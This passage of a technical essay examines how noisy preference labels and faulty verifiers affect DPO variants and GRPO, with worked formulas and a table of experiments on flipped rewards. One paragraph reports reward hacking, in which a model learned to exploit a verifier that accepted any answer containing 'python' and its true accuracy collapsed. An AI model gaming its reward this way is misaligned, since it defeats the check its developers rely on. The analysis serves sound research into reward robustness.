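If the groups have the same preferences, negative tilt works as intended. The group-robust objective gives more than half of the weight to B, the unreliable group, even though a model that learned from A would serve B's members just as well. Correct pairs still outnumber wrong ones three to one within B, so the model would probably become less confident rather than learn the reverse preference.

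If A and B have different tastes, the group-robust objective helps B, whereas negative tilt gives almost no weight to B's correctly recorded preferences and keeps the wrongly recorded ones, because those happen to agree with A's. About 99% of the remaining weight on B's pairs would then be on errors.

B has the higher loss in both cases, so the loss can't show which method to use. Asking some annotators in B to judge the same pairs again would help. If they often contradict their earlier choices, the records are unreliable; otherwise, B probably has different tastes. Some inconsistency would remain even with careful recording. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that human preferences are inherently noisy and that collecting more data is unlikely to settle them. When members of a group really split 75 to 25 over a pair, the lowest achievable loss is 0.56, the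 same as when everyone agrees and a quarter of the records are wrong.

A method called "robust" can also move weight either toward corrupted data or away from it. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains DPO against the worst shift in the prompt distribution within a set limit. That shift puts more weight on prompts with high losses, including any whose preferences were recorded backwards. The weight shares above are calculated from the formulas, but measuring the resulting harm would require training runs with different error rates in different groups.

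### Rare successes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, the model attempts each question several times, and a program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. It might compare the final answer with an answer key or run a piece of code against tests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

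over the attempts at the same question, which it calls a group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. With 16 attempts:

| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Success, without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.06 |

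A lone success counts 3.9 times as much as a success on a question that the model solves half of the time. Subtracting the average alone would make it count 1.9 times as much, and dividing by the standard deviation doubles that. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that the division weights an improvement on a question with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives the hardest and easiest questions the most weight. Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits the division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for a lone success, omitting it shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 with 8 attempts and about 10 with 64 to 128.

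Extra weight on hard questions is not necessarily a fault. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that comparing attempts within a group gives a biased estimate of their value, even when the rewards are correct. It also argues that the size of this bias depends on difficulty and that the division does not remove it.

Suppose the model gets all 16 attempts at a hard question wrong. With a perfect verifier, every reward is zero and the question has no effect on training. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, it has a 24% chance of accepting exactly one of the 16, and that wrong answer gets an advantage of 3.87. If the model gets all 16 attempts at an easy question right, a single wrongly rejected answer gets −3.87.

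Most of the accepted answers to very hard questions can be wrong even when the verifier rarely errs. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and every correct one, then 2% of accepted answers are wrong on a question the model solves half the time, and 66% are wrong on a question it solves 1% of the time. Accepted answers are mostly wrong when the verifier's error rate exceeds roughly the model's true success rate. A similar rule applies to error sets, where label errors make up the majority once the noise rate exceeds the minority's share.

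But random errors also weaken the emphasis on hard questions. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out that these errors keep the standard deviation of the rewards away from zero. If the verifier misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then by their formula the errors reduce the weight on a real improvement by 20% at a success rate of one half and by 46% at one in 16. The hardest questions therefore supply more false rewards and less useful signal.

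### Experiments with faulty verifiers

Several experiments found that random errors do little harm. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a small model on school mathematics with GRPO and flipped some of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*, which is the source for the results below from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), *Rate or Fate?* (2026), and an experiment by Lv and colleagues. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put wrong answers in the answer key instead of flipping rewards.

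| Study | Model and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, mathematics | 10% of rewards flipped | Kept 91% and 106% of the gain in two runs |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, mathematics | 30% of rewards flipped | Kept 61% and 83% of the gain |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rewards flipped on 40% of questions | 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% flipped | Training collapsed |
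| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Code | 10% of single attempts flipped | 3.0 to 4.7 points lower |
| *Rate or Fate?* | Qwen2.5-3B, code | Error rates for right and wrong answers add up to 70% | 14.6% to 16.0% solved, against 20.8% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% of answer keys wrong | 1.5 points lower |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | All answer keys wrong | 9.8 points lower |

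The lower figure in *Rate or Fate?* comes from a verifier that erred mostly by granting rewards, and the higher figure comes from one that erred mostly by withholding them. Hou measured the 30% result on a different set of questions and earlier in training. Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, so their result isn't evidence about GRPO's division.

Hou explains the small loss at 10% flips by arguing that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of random flips on the average reward. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula contradicts this, because flips can change the standard deviation too. On a question with a success rate of one half, 10% flips leave the standard deviation unchanged but shrink the useful part of the advantage by 20%. Hou's optimiser rescales its steps, which could offset a uniform shrinkage, and averaging over many attempts reduces the remaining noise.

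Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". True accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The model did not learn to exploit the error when the false reward came only half of the time. Imperfect tests don't always cause harm. In another experiment in the survey, incomplete code tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without lowering accuracy on new problems.

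Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", including wrong answers. They mean that accepted answers become more common than they were in the starting model. Almost none of these experiments can show whether one objective amplifies those answers more than another. They compare clean with faulty rewards under one method, which measures the harm from bad data but not how much of it comes from the division.

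Zhu and Kang come closest to testing the effect of the division. With half of the answer keys wrong and 16 attempts per question, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division, did no better than GRPO, and neither did four other variants. All of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answer keys. If the division had been causing much of the damage, removing it should have helped.

The test has three limits. Dr. GRPO also drops a correction for answer length, so the comparison changes two things. Zhu and Kang do not report Dr. GRPO's results with a correct key, so readers cannot compare how steeply the two methods fell. Finally, the wrong keys were the model's own typical mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on a fully wrong key than on a correct one, so many of the false successes were common, and the division gives common successes no special weight.

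Hou compared versions of GRPO with and without the division, but only with a correct verifier. Average final accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across the versions, and the best version's lead over standard GRPO was no larger than the variation between runs.

Real annotation errors can reduce a model's accuracy whatever the training objective. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) were wrong. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained with GRPO on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards did not consistently help.

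The choice of model also limits what these results can show. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can also reconstruct more than half of that benchmark's problems from their opening words, so the problems were probably in its pretraining data. Small drops in performance under noisy rewards may partly reflect what such a model had already learned in pretraining.

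A direct test of the division would need four runs on a model from another family. Two runs would use the division and two would not, and in each pair, one run would have correct rewards and the other would have false rewards added only on hard questions. Checking the accepted answers by hand for questions with one or two successes would show how many of the largest advantages went to wrong answers. This check is much like relabelling the most heavily weighted examples in a classifier's training data.
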